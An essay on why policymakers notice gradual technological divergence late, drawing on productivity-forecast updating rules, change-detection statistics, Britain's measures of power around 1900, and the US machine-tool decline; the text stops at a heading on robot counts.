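# Why policymakers notice gradual technological divergence late, and how to detect it sooner

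## What gradual technological divergence is and why it poses a puzzle

Gradual technological divergence is a widening gap in technological capability, productivity or power between countries or between groups within one country. The gap grows in small steps over years, and no single event marks it. The largest historical example is the Great Divergence, in which the countries that industrialised first pulled away from the rest of the world. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the White House Council of Economic Advisers asked whether artificial intelligence will bring a second one. The paper is partly advocacy for the administration's AI policy, but the question is a fair one.

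Governments often seem to respond late to gradual technological divergence, which is puzzling because a gap that takes thirty years to open gives them thirty years to notice it. In *The Weary Titan*, a study of Britain between 1895 and 1905, Friedberg (2010) asks how political leaders come to realise that their country is losing relative power, and how they then try to respond.

In a gradual divergence, one economy's growth rate is slightly below another's year after year, and each year looks much like the one before. A sudden shock, such as a war or a banking collapse, doesn't pose the same puzzle, because the level of output drops within months and everyone can date the drop.

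Divergence does not require any country to get poorer. Relative decline means a falling share or rank, which can happen while a country's own output grows. Robert Ralston, a political scientist at the University of Birmingham, pointed out in 2023 that a country can rise or fall relative to its own past and, independently, relative to other countries. A country in recession gains ground if its peers are in a worse one. Britain is the standard example of relative decline during growth. According to *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare* (Baumol, 1986), its share of world manufacturing exports fell from 43% in 1880 to 9% in 1973, yet the volume of its exports rose about tenfold between 1870 and 1979 and its output per hour of work nearly sevenfold. A minister who looked only at export volume and output per hour would have seen no sign of the decline.

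Shares of world GDP need careful reading because they also depend on how fast other economies grow. The Council of Economic Advisers puts the European Union at 27% of world GDP in 1980 and 14% in 2025, and attributes the fall to both fast growth in emerging markets and slow growth in Germany and other member states. Only the slow growth resembles a European failure. A steady share can also mislead. The United States had about a quarter of world GDP in 1980, 1995 and 2023, according to figures Ralston takes from a much-disputed tweet, but over that period China grew far faster than the United States while Japan fell back.

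Ordinary catch-up by a poorer country is harder to tell apart from divergence. Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explains catch-up through the age of machinery. When the leading country replaces an old machine, its productivity rises by as much as technology has improved since that machine was installed. A follower's machines were already out of date when installed, so replacing them with the best available raises productivity more. These gains shrink as the follower closes in, so catch-up tends to limit itself. They also depend on what Abramovitz calls social capability, roughly the schooling and institutions a country needs to use borrowed methods. Korea and Poland fit the pattern. OECD figures imply that output per hour rose from 27% of the US level in 1995 to 62% in 2024 in Korea, and from 39% to 62% in Poland. A country's lead can shrink in this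 way even if it has done nothing wrong.

The worrying case is a follower that catches up with the leader and then pulls ahead. In the estimates that Abramovitz uses, British output per hour was 114% of the American level in 1870, 100% in 1890 and 81% in 1913. The change up to 1890 is what catch-up would look like. Britain's relative level then fell by about 0.9% a year, but an observer in 1895 would have had little in these figures to show that the United States would pull ahead rather than stay level. Part of the gap reflects America's land and minerals rather than technique. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, writing in 2020, finds that Britain's relative decline was already under way by 1913, though historians still argue over whether late Victorian Britain "failed".

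### How small differences compound

The usual measure of an economy's technological level is labour productivity, the value it adds per hour worked, but this is only a rough proxy. Ireland ranks first in the OECD at $135.7 an hour, compared with $84.1 in the United States, largely because multinational firms book revenue and hold patents and other intellectual property in Ireland.

If two economies start at the same level and grow at 3% and 2% a year, the faster one is ahead by a factor of (1.03/1.02)^*t* after *t* years.

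| Years | Faster economy (start = 100) | Slower economy (start = 100) | Lead of the faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 102 | 1% |
| 10 | 134 | 122 | 10% |
| 25 | 209 | 164 | 28% |
| 50 | 438 | 269 | 63% |

The difference in growth rates stays at one percentage point from the first year to the fiftieth. If a 28% gap opened overnight between two equal countries, the one left behind would treat it as a national emergency, but when the same gap opens over 25 years, incomes rise in both countries.

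A milder divergence has taken place between the United States and Europe. According to the OECD, output per hour grew by 1.8% a year in the United States between 1995 and 2024, and by 1.1% in both the European Union and Japan. EU productivity fell from roughly 90% of the US level in 2000 to 75% in 2024, and Japan's fell from 73% to 62%. The EU's relative decline averaged about 0.6 percentage points a year, too little to make headlines in any single year.

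### Whether a slow gap is a crisis

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020), a paper on crisis management, defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and across places, first appears in smaller precursor events, draws uneven attention and gets too little response from the authorities. The paper places creeping crises in a grid, taken from earlier work by 't Hart and Boin, that sorts crises by how fast they begin and how fast they end.

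| | Ends fast | Ends slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Begins fast** | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| **Begins slowly** | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

The Cuban missile crisis is a classic fast-burning crisis, while climate change and refugee flows are slow-burning ones. A technological gap has the timing of a slow-burning crisis, with no clear beginning or end. Often nobody is clearly responsible for it either. Boin and colleagues argue that creeping crises are handled by neither the officials who manage agreed risks nor those who handle emergencies, so early on nobody has the job of organising a response.

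The rest of the definition fits less well, beginning with "widely shared". One country's lost position goes to another, and even the loser may benefit. Baumol treats productivity growth among industrial countries as a kind of public good, because rivals copy the innovations and consumers everywhere buy the cheaper products. British households paid less for cameras and television sets than they would have if Japan had stagnated. But Baumol concedes that the long-run data give little support to one part of this theory, that one country's investment raises wages in others. British real wages were about 2.5 times German ones around 1860; by 1980 German wages were 1.7 times British. Abramovitz suggests that a leader might really suffer, because it is harder for an industry shrinking under foreign competition to keep up with the technological frontier, let alone advance it.

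Whether a neighbour's technological progress is a threat depends on what a country fears losing. If the concern is living standards, the progress is mostly welcome. But military strength and bargaining power depend on a country's rank, so cheap cameras do not make up for falling behind. Even then, the threat is only to the country losing ground, and its neighbour's government may regard the same trend as a success.

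The idea of precursor events also fits technological divergence poorly. Forest fires can alert people to a warming climate. A productivity gap may close some factories, but factories also close routinely in economies that are pulling ahead. Boin and colleagues separate creeping crises from chronic problems such as poverty or budget shortages, which are not new and have less potential to mobilise a whole society. Some slow losses of competitiveness probably belong with the chronic problems. The term "creeping crisis" suits gaps that endanger something a society depends on, and is a loose analogy for the others.

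### Three delays

The phrase "the government noticed too late" combines several delays. In a 1948 paper on taxes, money and the business cycle, the economist Milton Friedman distinguished the delay between the need for action and its recognition, the delay between recognition and action, and the delay between the action and its effects. Textbooks such as Lumen Learning's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal & Monetary Policy* call the first the recognition lag and the second the decision lag. For a gradual gap, the recognition lag runs from the change of trend until policymakers accept that it has happened, and the decision lag runs from then until they decide to act. The policy then takes time to work.

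Friedman thought that law and administration could do little to shorten the wait for a policy's effects, and that the decision lag varied widely with the tool. A central bank can buy bonds promptly, a tax change needs new forms and notices, and public spending takes longest to start. In 1948 he feared that help for a recession would arrive after the recovery and do harm. A slow trend may not reverse on its own, and the harm from delay is the damage that accumulates in the meantime.

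To illustrate how the delays add up, suppose the government of the slower-growing country in the 3%-and-2% example takes five years to recognise the gap and five more to decide on a policy, which then takes ten years to equalise the growth rates. The gap is 5% at recognition, 10% at the decision and 22% when it stops widening. Perfect statistics would remove the first five years, but the gap would still reach about 16% before it stopped widening.

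It matters whether the longer delay was in noticing or in deciding, because people often say "noticed late" when policymakers decided late. Warnings about the falling US share of chip manufacturing came well before the response. Boin and colleagues describe a clearer example from outside technology. Dutch experts warned for years about organised crime, yet politicians professed shock when an assassin killed the lawyer Derk Wiersum in Amsterdam in September 2019. It is hard to tell from outside whether they had failed to take in the warnings or had declined to act on them, because politicians who admit to having seen a problem become answerable for it and so have a motive to look surprised. Better measurement helps with a failure to notice, but not when politicians already know about the problem.

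### The argument for late response

The case for expecting governments to respond late, and for minding if they do, rests on four premises:

1. Yearly changes are small beside the noise in the statistics.
2. The measures that governments usually watch miss the change.
3. Political attention needs an event, and a gradual gap does not supply one.
4. Delay makes the gap much more costly to reverse.

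Noise and poor measures would lengthen the recognition lag. The lack of an event could also lengthen it, and could delay a decision even when officials understand the gap. Any one of these three would be enough to make a response late, and lateness matters because the gap is costly to reverse. Each of these four claims is empirical and may be true of some gaps but not others.

Recent figures show how much the gap in productivity growth varies from year to year. Labour productivity grew by 2.2% in the United States and 0.2% in the EU in 2024, then by 1.7% and 1.4% in 2025 on preliminary estimates, according to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026). The gap was therefore 2.0 points in 2024 and 0.3 points in 2025, compared with a long-run gap of about 0.7 points a year.

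Measures can fail because they are slow to change. The Council of Economic Advisers calls total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, a lagging indicator because it moves only after the outcome of interest has begun to change. The Council prefers leading indicators, such as research spending on AI, which tend to move beforehand. Measures can also disagree about whether a gap is widening, which gives finance ministers an understandable reason to be unsure. The European slippage described above appears when statisticians value every year's output at the prices of one fixed year. When they use each year's own prices, the EU has *gained* five points on the United States in output per hour since 1995, according to BBVA Research's *What do we mean when we compare productivity across countries*. The OECD regards the American lead as solid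 whichever year's prices are used, but advises caution about its size.

The premise about attention draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that puts a neglected problem on the political agenda. Boin and colleagues give the example of AIDS, which the Reagan administration began to treat as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. They also allow that a society may see a creeping crisis clearly and choose to live with it because many people value the conditions that produce it. Cheap imports are a likely example. A government that has weighed a gap and decided to leave it alone has not responded late, so anyone testing the argument has to exclude such cases.

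If a government could close a gap as cheaply in twenty years as today, it would lose some income by waiting but not much else. The fear is lock-in, a state in which reversing the gap costs far more than preventing it would have. Lock-in may not be the normal case, because a country that falls behind can borrow the leader's methods. By Abramovitz's calculations, the average productivity gap between the United States and 15 other industrial countries grew by 39% between 1938 and 1950. It then narrowed exceptionally fast over the next quarter of a century. But those countries still had the schools, firms and experience of large-scale production that they needed to use American methods. A country that has let an industry's engineers and suppliers disperse may have much less of what it needs to catch up.

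## How long noisy statistics conceal a change of trend

The United States is the best place to test the claim that yearly changes are small beside the noise, because published forecasts record what officials there believed about productivity growth at each date. US output per hour grew by about 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, by about 1.5% until the mid-1990s, by about 3% again until the mid-2000s, and by about 1.5% for well over a decade after that. But growth in single years has ranged from about −2% to 7%, according to *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026), a speech by the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. These changes happened within one country, but a similar change opens a gap between two countries when only one of them goes through it.

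Long before that speech, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, had collected official estimates of the trend. The Council of Economic Advisers put it at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, reaching the figure that economists now accept six years after the slowdown of 1973. The Congressional Budget Office was also slow to raise its estimate when growth picked up, going from 1.3% in 1995 to only 1.5% in 1998, then jumping to 2.7% by 2001. Individual experts were slow too. Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1% in 1997, which was the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon raised his estimate from 1.85% in 1999 to 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

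According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), economists widely believe that the delay in the 1970s contributed to that decade's inflation because policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow without pushing up prices.

### A rule that reproduces the forecasts

Edge and colleagues found that one line of arithmetic describes these estimates very well:

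new estimate = old estimate + λ × (observed growth − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the latest year's growth minus the growth the forecaster expected. The gain, λ, is the share of the surprise that the forecaster treats as lasting rather than as noise. Suppose the old estimate is 1.5% and growth comes in at 3%. The surprise is 1.5 points, and with λ = 0.115, the paper's main value, the new estimate is 1.5 + 0.115 × 1.5, or about 1.67%.

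If growth has permanently moved to 3%, the estimated trend closes 11.5% of its remaining gap to that rate each year. The unrecognised share of the shift after *n* years is therefore 0.885^*n*, which falls to a half after about 5.7 years and to a tenth after about 19.

The right gain depends on how much the trend usually moves compared with the noise. A gain of 0.115 suits a trend whose typical yearly movement is about an eighth as large as the yearly noise. Nobody knows that ratio well, and one of the estimates that Edge and colleagues cite has a margin of error that includes zero, which would mean the trend never moves. They therefore also tried gains of about 0.08 and 0.22.

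| Gain (λ) | Half of a lasting shift recognised after | 90% recognised after | Effect of one freak year, 3 points above trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 8.3 years | 28 years | +0.24 points |
| 0.115 | 5.7 years | 19 years | +0.35 points |
| 0.22 | 2.8 years | 9 years | +0.66 points |

The last column shows why forecasters don't just choose a high gain. With the highest gain, the rule's estimate of the US trend fell from 2.8% in January 1974 to 1.3% in January 1975. The lower figure was about right, but it resulted from a deep recession, and by 1977 the estimate had risen to 1.9%. In 2004 the same gain gave a trend of 3.2%, a percentage point above the official estimates.

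Actual forecasts adjusted faster than the table suggests, with the Council recognising nearly all of the 1970s slowdown within six years. The table assumes a shift with no noise, but the recession pushed measured growth below even the new trend, which lowered the estimates sooner. When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the growth figures that forecasters had at the time, it closely matched the rises and falls in the forecasters' estimates, including a dip in 1997. Williams reports that the rule has continued to track professional forecasts in the two decades since, which is a much better test than fitting past data.

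The forecasters were about as slow as the noise justified, which partly defends them. But the rule is the best available only if the trend drifts a little every year. If the trend instead stays constant for decades and then jumps, a forecaster who knows that can do better.

Households and firms seem to have been slow too. In the economic model that Edge and colleagues used, people who immediately recognise a lasting acceleration feel richer and expect higher interest rates, which causes investment and employment to fall sharply. But both boomed in the late 1990s, and the model produces a boom only if people learn gradually, at roughly the pace of the updating rule. This evidence is indirect and depends on the model being right, but it suggests that the recognition lag is not limited to governments.

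### The shortest wait that the noise allows

A simple test gives a sense of how long anyone would have to wait. Assume that growth each year is the trend plus a random error of typical size *s* (its standard deviation), that the errors in different years are independent, that the old trend is known exactly, and that the trend changed by *d* on a known date. The average of *n* years of growth then has a typical error of *s*/√*n*. Statisticians usually ask for a difference of about two such errors before they call it real. Setting *d* = 2*s*/√*n* and solving for *n* gives

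*n* = (2*s*/*d*)²

Edge and colleagues found that the noise in yearly US productivity growth was about as large as the shifts in trend of the 1970s and 1990s. When the noise (*s*) equals the shift (*d*), the shift takes four years to detect. The wait grows with the square of *s*/*d*, so with the same noise, a shift half as large takes four times as long, or 16 years, and one a quarter as large takes 64 years.

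A gap between two countries is harder to detect because both sets of statistics are noisy. Between 2005 and 2018, a fairly calm period for US growth, yearly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics varied by about 1 point around their average. If another economy's figures are just as noisy and their errors are unrelated, the difference between the two has noise of about 1.4 points. A new gap of 0.7 points a year, the long-run difference between the United States and the EU, would then take (2 × 1.4/0.7)² = 16 years to confirm. By that time the slower economy would be about 11% behind. The gap would take less time to confirm if the two economies shared booms and recessions, because some of the noise would cancel out.

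The other assumptions mostly make detection look faster than it is. In practice, analysts don't know when the trend changed, and they have to estimate the old trend. Recessions and recoveries also make neighbouring years move together, so ten years of data hold less information than ten independent observations would. Even if every assumption holds, there's only a 50% chance that the measured shift will exceed two standard errors after *n* years.

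### Adding up small deviations

The statistician E. S. Page devised the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, to detect a change whose timing isn't known in advance. The user picks a reference value halfway between the old average and the new one they fear. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas 2026), a set of lecture slides, this choice detects a shift of that size fastest for a given rate of false alarms. The user subtracts each year's figure from the reference value and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero whenever it would go negative. The total stays near zero while the old trend lasts and tends to climb after a slowdown. When it crosses a chosen threshold, the user declares a change.

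In the slowdown of the mid-2000s, for example, an old trend of 3% and a feared new one of 1.5% give a reference value of 2.25%. The growth figures are again from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Year | Growth (%) | 2.25 minus growth | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.9 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 2005 | 2.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2006 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 2007 | 1.7 | 0.55 | 1.75 |
| 2008 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 2.90 |
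| 2009 | 3.6 | −1.35 | 1.55 |
| 2010 | 3.4 | −1.15 | 0.40 |
| 2011 | 0.0 | 2.25 | 2.65 |
| 2012 | 0.9 | 1.35 | 4.00 |

A threshold of 1 gives an alarm in 2006, and a threshold of 2.5 gives one in 2008. A threshold of 3 doesn't give one until 2012, because two strong years after the financial crisis brought the total back almost to zero. This test makes the method look better than it would have in real time, since it uses revised figures and growth rates that economists worked out afterwards.

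A low threshold looks best here only because the slowdown was real. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of these methods by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), gives a simulated example in which the average rises by a tenth of the noise after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 (on a different scale from the one above) detects the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would detect it sooner, but it also gives a false alarm at observation 112.

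Every method must trade fewer false alarms against a longer delay. When false alarms are rare, the shortest average delay that any method can achieve is roughly 2(*s*/*d*)² × ln *T*, where *T* is the average time between false alarms. (This is the general formula in Xie and colleagues, applied to bell-shaped noise.) Because the ratio of noise to shift is squared, halving the shift quadruples this minimum delay, just as it quadruples the wait in the simple test. The delay grows only with the logarithm of *T*. With *s* equal to *d*, cutting false alarms from one in 50 years to one in 500 adds about 4.6 years. Whether the longer delay is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

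### When the figures themselves change

Statistical agencies revise growth figures for years, but forecasters have to work with real-time data, the figures available at a given date. In January 1997, the official figures showed that US productivity had grown by 0.7% in 1996, so an economist who looked for the computer boom in 1997 would have found a slowdown. The estimate for 1996 rose to 1.3% a year later, 2.5% by January 1999 and 2.7% by January 2000.

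*Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) examines the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular poll of private economists. Their median forecast for productivity growth over the next ten years stayed at 1.5% from 1992 to 1998. The data available at the time gave them little reason to raise it. In February 1997, the published average for the previous ten years was just 0.7%.

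Part of the change came from new definitions. Statisticians began to count software as investment in late 1999, and the new methods also raised measured economic growth in earlier years, by more in 1987–94 than in 1995–98. The forecasters in the survey raised their long-run estimates by 0.7 points between early 1999 and early 2000, and they attributed about 0.2 points of that to the new methods.

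Bad data explain only part of the delay. When Edge and colleagues reran their updating rule on the figures as revised by 2004, the misleading dip of 1997 nearly disappeared, but the estimated trend still rose only from 1.7% in 1995 to 2.0% in 2001. In the 1970s, by contrast, the early figures made the slowdown look worse than it was, so economists recognised it sooner. The rule's estimate fell by 1.2 points over the decade on real-time data, compared with 0.6 points on revised data.

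Late recognition can also lead forecasters to expect fast growth when it is about to slow. Kishor notes that by 2004 they had raised their ten-year growth forecast to 2.5%, just as the boom was ending, and growth over the next decade was 1.3%. They had cut the forecast to 1.3% by 2023, but by early 2026, with AI in the news, they had raised it to 1.8%.

### Looking at pay and spending as well

James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried to detect changes in the productivity trend sooner by using more than one data series. In standard growth theory, technical progress raises output, real pay and consumer spending, each measured per hour worked, at the same rate in the long run. In the short run, each series has its own noise, so a movement that appears in all three is more likely to be a change of trend than one that appears only in output per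 hour. Kahn and Rich also used hours worked to separate out the business cycle.

The model assumes that the shared trend switches occasionally between two growth rates, estimated at about 2.9% and 1.3% a year. Each quarter it gives a probability that the economy is in the fast-growth state. If trends do change in jumps rather than gradually, the model can respond faster than the updating rule without reacting to every good or bad year.

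The extra series made a large difference. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone could not establish the acceleration of the 1990s, even after allowing for the business cycle. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) reports a similar result for a later model that does not use pay or spending data. With data only up to 1997, the model's probability of fast growth was rising but far from conclusive, even with revised figures. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), Kahn and Rich reran their own model on the data available each August. The probability rose clearly in 1998 and by 1999 nearly matched the estimate made with hindsight. They concluded that the model would have detected the acceleration within two years, well before economists agreed on it.

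A two-year delay is impressive, but it is counted from 1997, the date their model gives for the change. Edge and colleagues put the start in the middle of the decade, and counting from 1995 makes the delay about four years. Kahn and Rich also built the model already knowing that growth had slowed in the 1970s and sped up in the 1990s. Adding series doesn't remove every error either, since a faulty price index, for instance, could distort all three at once. Kahn and Rich tried adding the stock market too, but found it too volatile to help.

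### The verdict of November 2006

The mid-2000s slowdown was a fairer test because the model already existed. From the middle of 2005, weak growth in real pay raised the model's probability of slow growth, though it stayed well below 50%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised pay growth upwards. In the November 2006 article, Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm", put the probability of slow growth below 5%, and judged that the trend was still nearly 3%.

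According to most later research, the slowdown had already begun. Fernald (2015), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, places its start before the recession of 2007–09 and finds it in industries that produce information technology or use it heavily, which fits the end of a computer boom better than a financial crisis. Kahn and Rich also changed their minds. In *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, Kahn and Rich (2011) recount that the model put a high probability on a slowdown beginning in 2004 when they ran it in August 2007, but not in June. The result changed mainly because a data revision had lowered estimated productivity growth for the previous three years.

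The pay figures behind the 2005 alarm were wrong, but its conclusion was probably right, and withdrawing it was the worse mistake. According to the Cleveland Fed article, which Kahn and Rich co-wrote, the model detected this shift within about two years too. The article compares the model's results from each August, which show the probability of fast growth falling in 2006 and settling near its final level in 2007. This comparison misses the withdrawal in November 2006, which fell between two of those dates. After a strong recovery in 2009, the model again put the probability of fast growth above 0.5, until revisions in August 2011 raised the probability of slow growth from about 0.4 to 0.9.

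Some economists would judge the 2006 verdict less harshly. Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald’s Calculations than He Does* (2014) argues that the slowdown of the mid-2000s was small and that a much larger one followed the financial crisis. If so, the shift in 2006 would have taken much longer to detect, because detection time grows with the square of the ratio of noise to shift.

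*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, disagrees more deeply. It studies total factor productivity rather than output per hour, using a model of the whole economy in which people's beliefs about the trend can differ from the truth. It finds only one lasting change, a near-halving of trend growth in the early 1970s, which households and firms took up to three decades to absorb. It attributes the fast growth of the late 1990s to a run of good luck. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the data favour this account over one with no change by only about five to one, and several other studies do find a faster trend in the 1990s. But if the paper is right, the forecasters who left their estimates alone in 1998 were correct, and those who raised them in 2000 mistook noise for a trend.

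## When the usual measures mislead: Britain around 1900 and factory automation since the 1970s

Productivity figures are noisy and arrive late, so officials have often preferred to track things they can count, such as exports, battleships, machine tools or robots. But a precise count of the wrong thing can hide a gap for longer than noisy data would. It can also lead people to fear a gap that doesn't exist, as happened recently with China's factory robots.

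### What makes a measure valid

A measure of gradual divergence has to track the capability that matters, mean the same thing in every country, and change early enough for a government to act. These conditions often conflict. Output per hour is close to what most governments care about, but it changes only after firms have bought new equipment and learned to use it. Research spending changes early, but a lot of research produces nothing useful.

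New technologies are the hardest to compare across countries because countries haven't yet agreed on what to count. Japan's robot association for years counted simple mechanical handling devices that American firms did not call robots, so the difference between the two countries' robot counts in the 1980s was partly a difference in definitions. Müller (2025), in *World Robotics 2025*, warns of a break in the Japanese series between 2000 and 2001, when statisticians harmonised the definitions.

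### What British officials counted

Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* describes how British officials tried to judge their country's industrial, financial, naval and military power between 1895 and 1905. They had no official figures for national income, and no department compared Britain's overall power with that of its rivals. Each part of the government used its own simple measure.

| Kind of power | What officials mainly watched | What they could miss |
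|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Value of exports | Changes in prices, and faster growth elsewhere |
| Financial | Public spending and the income tax rate | How much more the country could pay in an emergency |
| Naval | Battleships, compared with the next two fleets | New navies outside Europe |
| Military | Troops needed to defend India from Russia | A war on the European continent |

The argument over industry came to a head in 1903, when Joseph Chamberlain left the cabinet to campaign for tariffs. In a speech in Glasgow that October, he compared exports in 1872 and 1902. Their value had risen by only 7.5%, while the population had grown by 30%. Free traders replied that 1872 was a boom year with unusually high prices. Prices fell by about a third over those decades, so the volume of exports rose by about 60%. Chamberlain was still right that Britain's competitors were growing faster, but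 nobody could establish that from British exports alone. A royal commission might have sorted out the figures, but the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, failed to form one, according to the review essay *The foreign policy of a declining power* (1991).

Steel output was a clearer signal, because a ton of steel is much the same in every country and the industry published its tonnages every year. American output passed Britain's in 1886, and German output did so in 1893. By 1900 Britain made about 5.0 million tons a year, Germany 6.3 million and the United States 10.3 million, according to Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

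Britain, however, still made more steel per person than Germany in 1900, with about 0.12 tons compared with 0.11 in Germany and 0.14 in the United States. Total output is the better guide to how many ships and guns a country can build, while output per person is closer to a measure of productivity.

The financial measure, by contrast, made Britain look weaker than it was. The income tax rate rose from 3.3% in 1899 to 6.25% in 1902, during the Boer War, and the Treasury feared that the country could raise little more. In 1918 the standard rate reached 30%. Officials had measured what taxpayers were used to paying, which is a poor guide to what an economy can bear when voters think a war demands it.

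At sea, the government followed the two-power standard, a rule of 1889 that the Royal Navy should at least equal the next two fleets combined. Kennedy's earlier book, *The Rise and Fall of British Naval Mastery* (1976), counts 38 British battleships in 1883 against 40 in all other navies, and 62 against 96 in 1897. Britain's share of the world's battleships fell from 49% to 39% while its own fleet grew by more than half. The standard was a poor guide to this change because it compared Britain with only two rivals at a time. After 1900 the Admiralty also left the United States out of the calculation, which kept the standard achievable while Britain gave up its naval supremacy in the Americas. *The foreign policy of a declining power* remarks that Friedberg recognised how elastic the standard was but drew no general conclusion from it. One reasonable conclusion is that a measure gives little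 warning if the people it might embarrass can redefine it.

The army's planners concentrated on India. They calculated in detail how many soldiers Russia could bring towards the Afghan border on its new railways, and how many Britain would have to send in response. By 1904 Lord Kitchener, the commander in India, wanted more than 100,000 reinforcements. The war with Russia never happened, and in August 1914 the government was still debating whether to send its troops to the Continent or keep them at home to maintain order.

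Friedberg thinks that officials' beliefs adapted slowly and unevenly. The 1991 review objects that case studies like these can hardly show that anyone adapted too slowly. A perfectly rational (Bayesian) observer revises a belief in proportion to the strength of the new evidence, so weak evidence justifies only a small revision. To show that British officials lagged behind such an observer, Friedberg would need to know how much each year's figures should have changed their beliefs. The review also finds the book's "Aesopian elements" obvious, meaning that Friedberg tells the story for its moral.

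The objection about speed is strong because noise can hide a change of trend for a long time. It is much weaker when applied to the choice of measures. For example, an official who drew exactly the right conclusions from the number of French and Russian battleships would still have learned nothing about the American fleet.

### When Germany thought it had caught up

The leaders of a rising country can also misjudge the balance of power. In *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, Tessman, Peltier and Higgins built a "Perceptions of Power" model of how German leaders saw the European powers between 1871 and 1914. They started from a standard six-component index, including population, iron and steel production, and military personnel. For each year, they calculated each country's average share of the total held by Germany, Britain, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary and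 Italy.

They then assumed that leaders move their old estimate part of the way towards the new figure each year. This uses the same arithmetic as the rule that reproduces productivity forecasts, except that the weight given to new information depends on whose power has changed and in which direction.

| News reaching German leaders | Weight on the new figure | Half of a lasting change recognised after |
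|---|---|---|
| Germany gains | 50% | 1 year |
| Germany loses | 10% | 6.6 years |
| Another country loses | 10% | 6.6 years |
| Another country gains | 2% | 34 years |

Suppose Britain starts with 30% of the total and loses 0.3 points a year, while Germany starts with 20% and gains 0.2. They reach parity after 20 years. German leaders who start with accurate estimates see their own gains about a year late, but they see Britain's losses up to nine years late, so they don't recognise parity until a little after year 25. A neighbour's rise is much harder for them to see. If Russia gained 0.3 points a year for 20 years, they would recognise only about 1.1 of the 6 points.

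Leaders in the model abandon this slow adjustment after a change of regime or a large war, and replace their old estimate with the latest figures. If a country loses a war to a weaker opponent, they lower their estimate of its military strength to the victor's level for four years, then phase out this discount over the next two. The main case is Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905. German leaders stressed Russia's strength before the war and were dismissive of it afterwards. When the discount ended around 1911, Russia would have seemed to recover alarmingly fast, partly because leaders had been underestimating it.

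Tessman and colleagues compared the model with German diplomatic documents and found that it tracks leaders' views better than the raw index does. The improvement was greatest for the date of parity with Britain and for the anxiety about Russia's recovery. This is decent evidence that leaders lag behind the figures, but weaker evidence of bias, because noise alone can justify a weight of about 10%. Noise can't justify treating good and bad news differently, so unequal weights would distinguish wishful thinking from caution. But Tessman and colleagues chose those weights by judgement, and they report that very different weights give similar results. If so, the documents provide little evidence about which weights are right.

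The index also leaves out the United States because the model covers only European powers. That is defensible for German war planning, but policymakers in London who made the same choice would have left out the country that was outgrowing Britain fastest.

### Machine tools in the 1970s and 1980s

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal, such as a lathe or a milling machine. Under numerical control, coded instructions guide the cutting instead of a skilled machinist turning handles. Engineers at MIT demonstrated the first numerically controlled milling machine in 1952 with US Air Force funding, and American builders led the field for the next two decades. Many of their machines were large and expensive, and aircraft makers were the natural customers. In the 1970s Japanese builders designed cheaper standard machines for small workshops, and most of them bought their controls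 from one supplier, Fanuc. By about 1980 numerically controlled machines made up roughly half of Japan's machine-tool output by value, well above the American share.

American sales showed little sign of trouble. Shipments reached a record of about $5 billion in 1981, partly because of inflation, and then fell by more than half in two years. Order books had looked even better, because American builders let orders pile up during the boom of the late 1970s instead of adding capacity. Customers who didn't want to wait bought Japanese machines. Full order books therefore reflected strong demand, but they were also one reason foreign competitors were gaining customers.

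Market shares, by contrast, showed American machine-tool makers losing business to foreign competitors. Imports made up about a tenth of American machine-tool purchases in the early 1970s, a quarter in 1981 and half in 1986. The United States made more than a quarter of the world's machine tools in the mid-1960s and about a tenth in 1986, and Japan became the largest producer in 1982. Exchange rates, rather than technology, explain part of this change, because the dollar rose by around half between 1980 and early 1985 and made imports cheaper. But the import share had already more than doubled before the dollar rose sharply.

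There were plenty of warnings. In 1976 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published *Manufacturing Technology*, which called for a national effort to raise factory productivity. A reader commenting on ameliakmichael's online essay *China's Robot Density is Overstated* recalls that in 1980 *Time* quoted a Carnegie Mellon professor who said that without robots America would "just continue to lose to Japan". In 1983 the National Academy of Engineering published a report on the machine-tool industry's competitive position.

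The policy response took longer. In 1982 a Florida builder, Houdaille Industries, asked the Reagan administration to deny a tax credit to firms that bought Japanese machines, and the administration refused the next year. In March 1983 the builders' trade association petitioned for import limits on grounds of national security. President Reagan decided in May 1986 to seek voluntary limits, and agreements with Japan and Taiwan took effect in 1987. While the association waited, imports rose from about a third of the market to half. Most of that delay was a decision lag, since the government had the import figures from the petition at the start.

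### How many robots each country has

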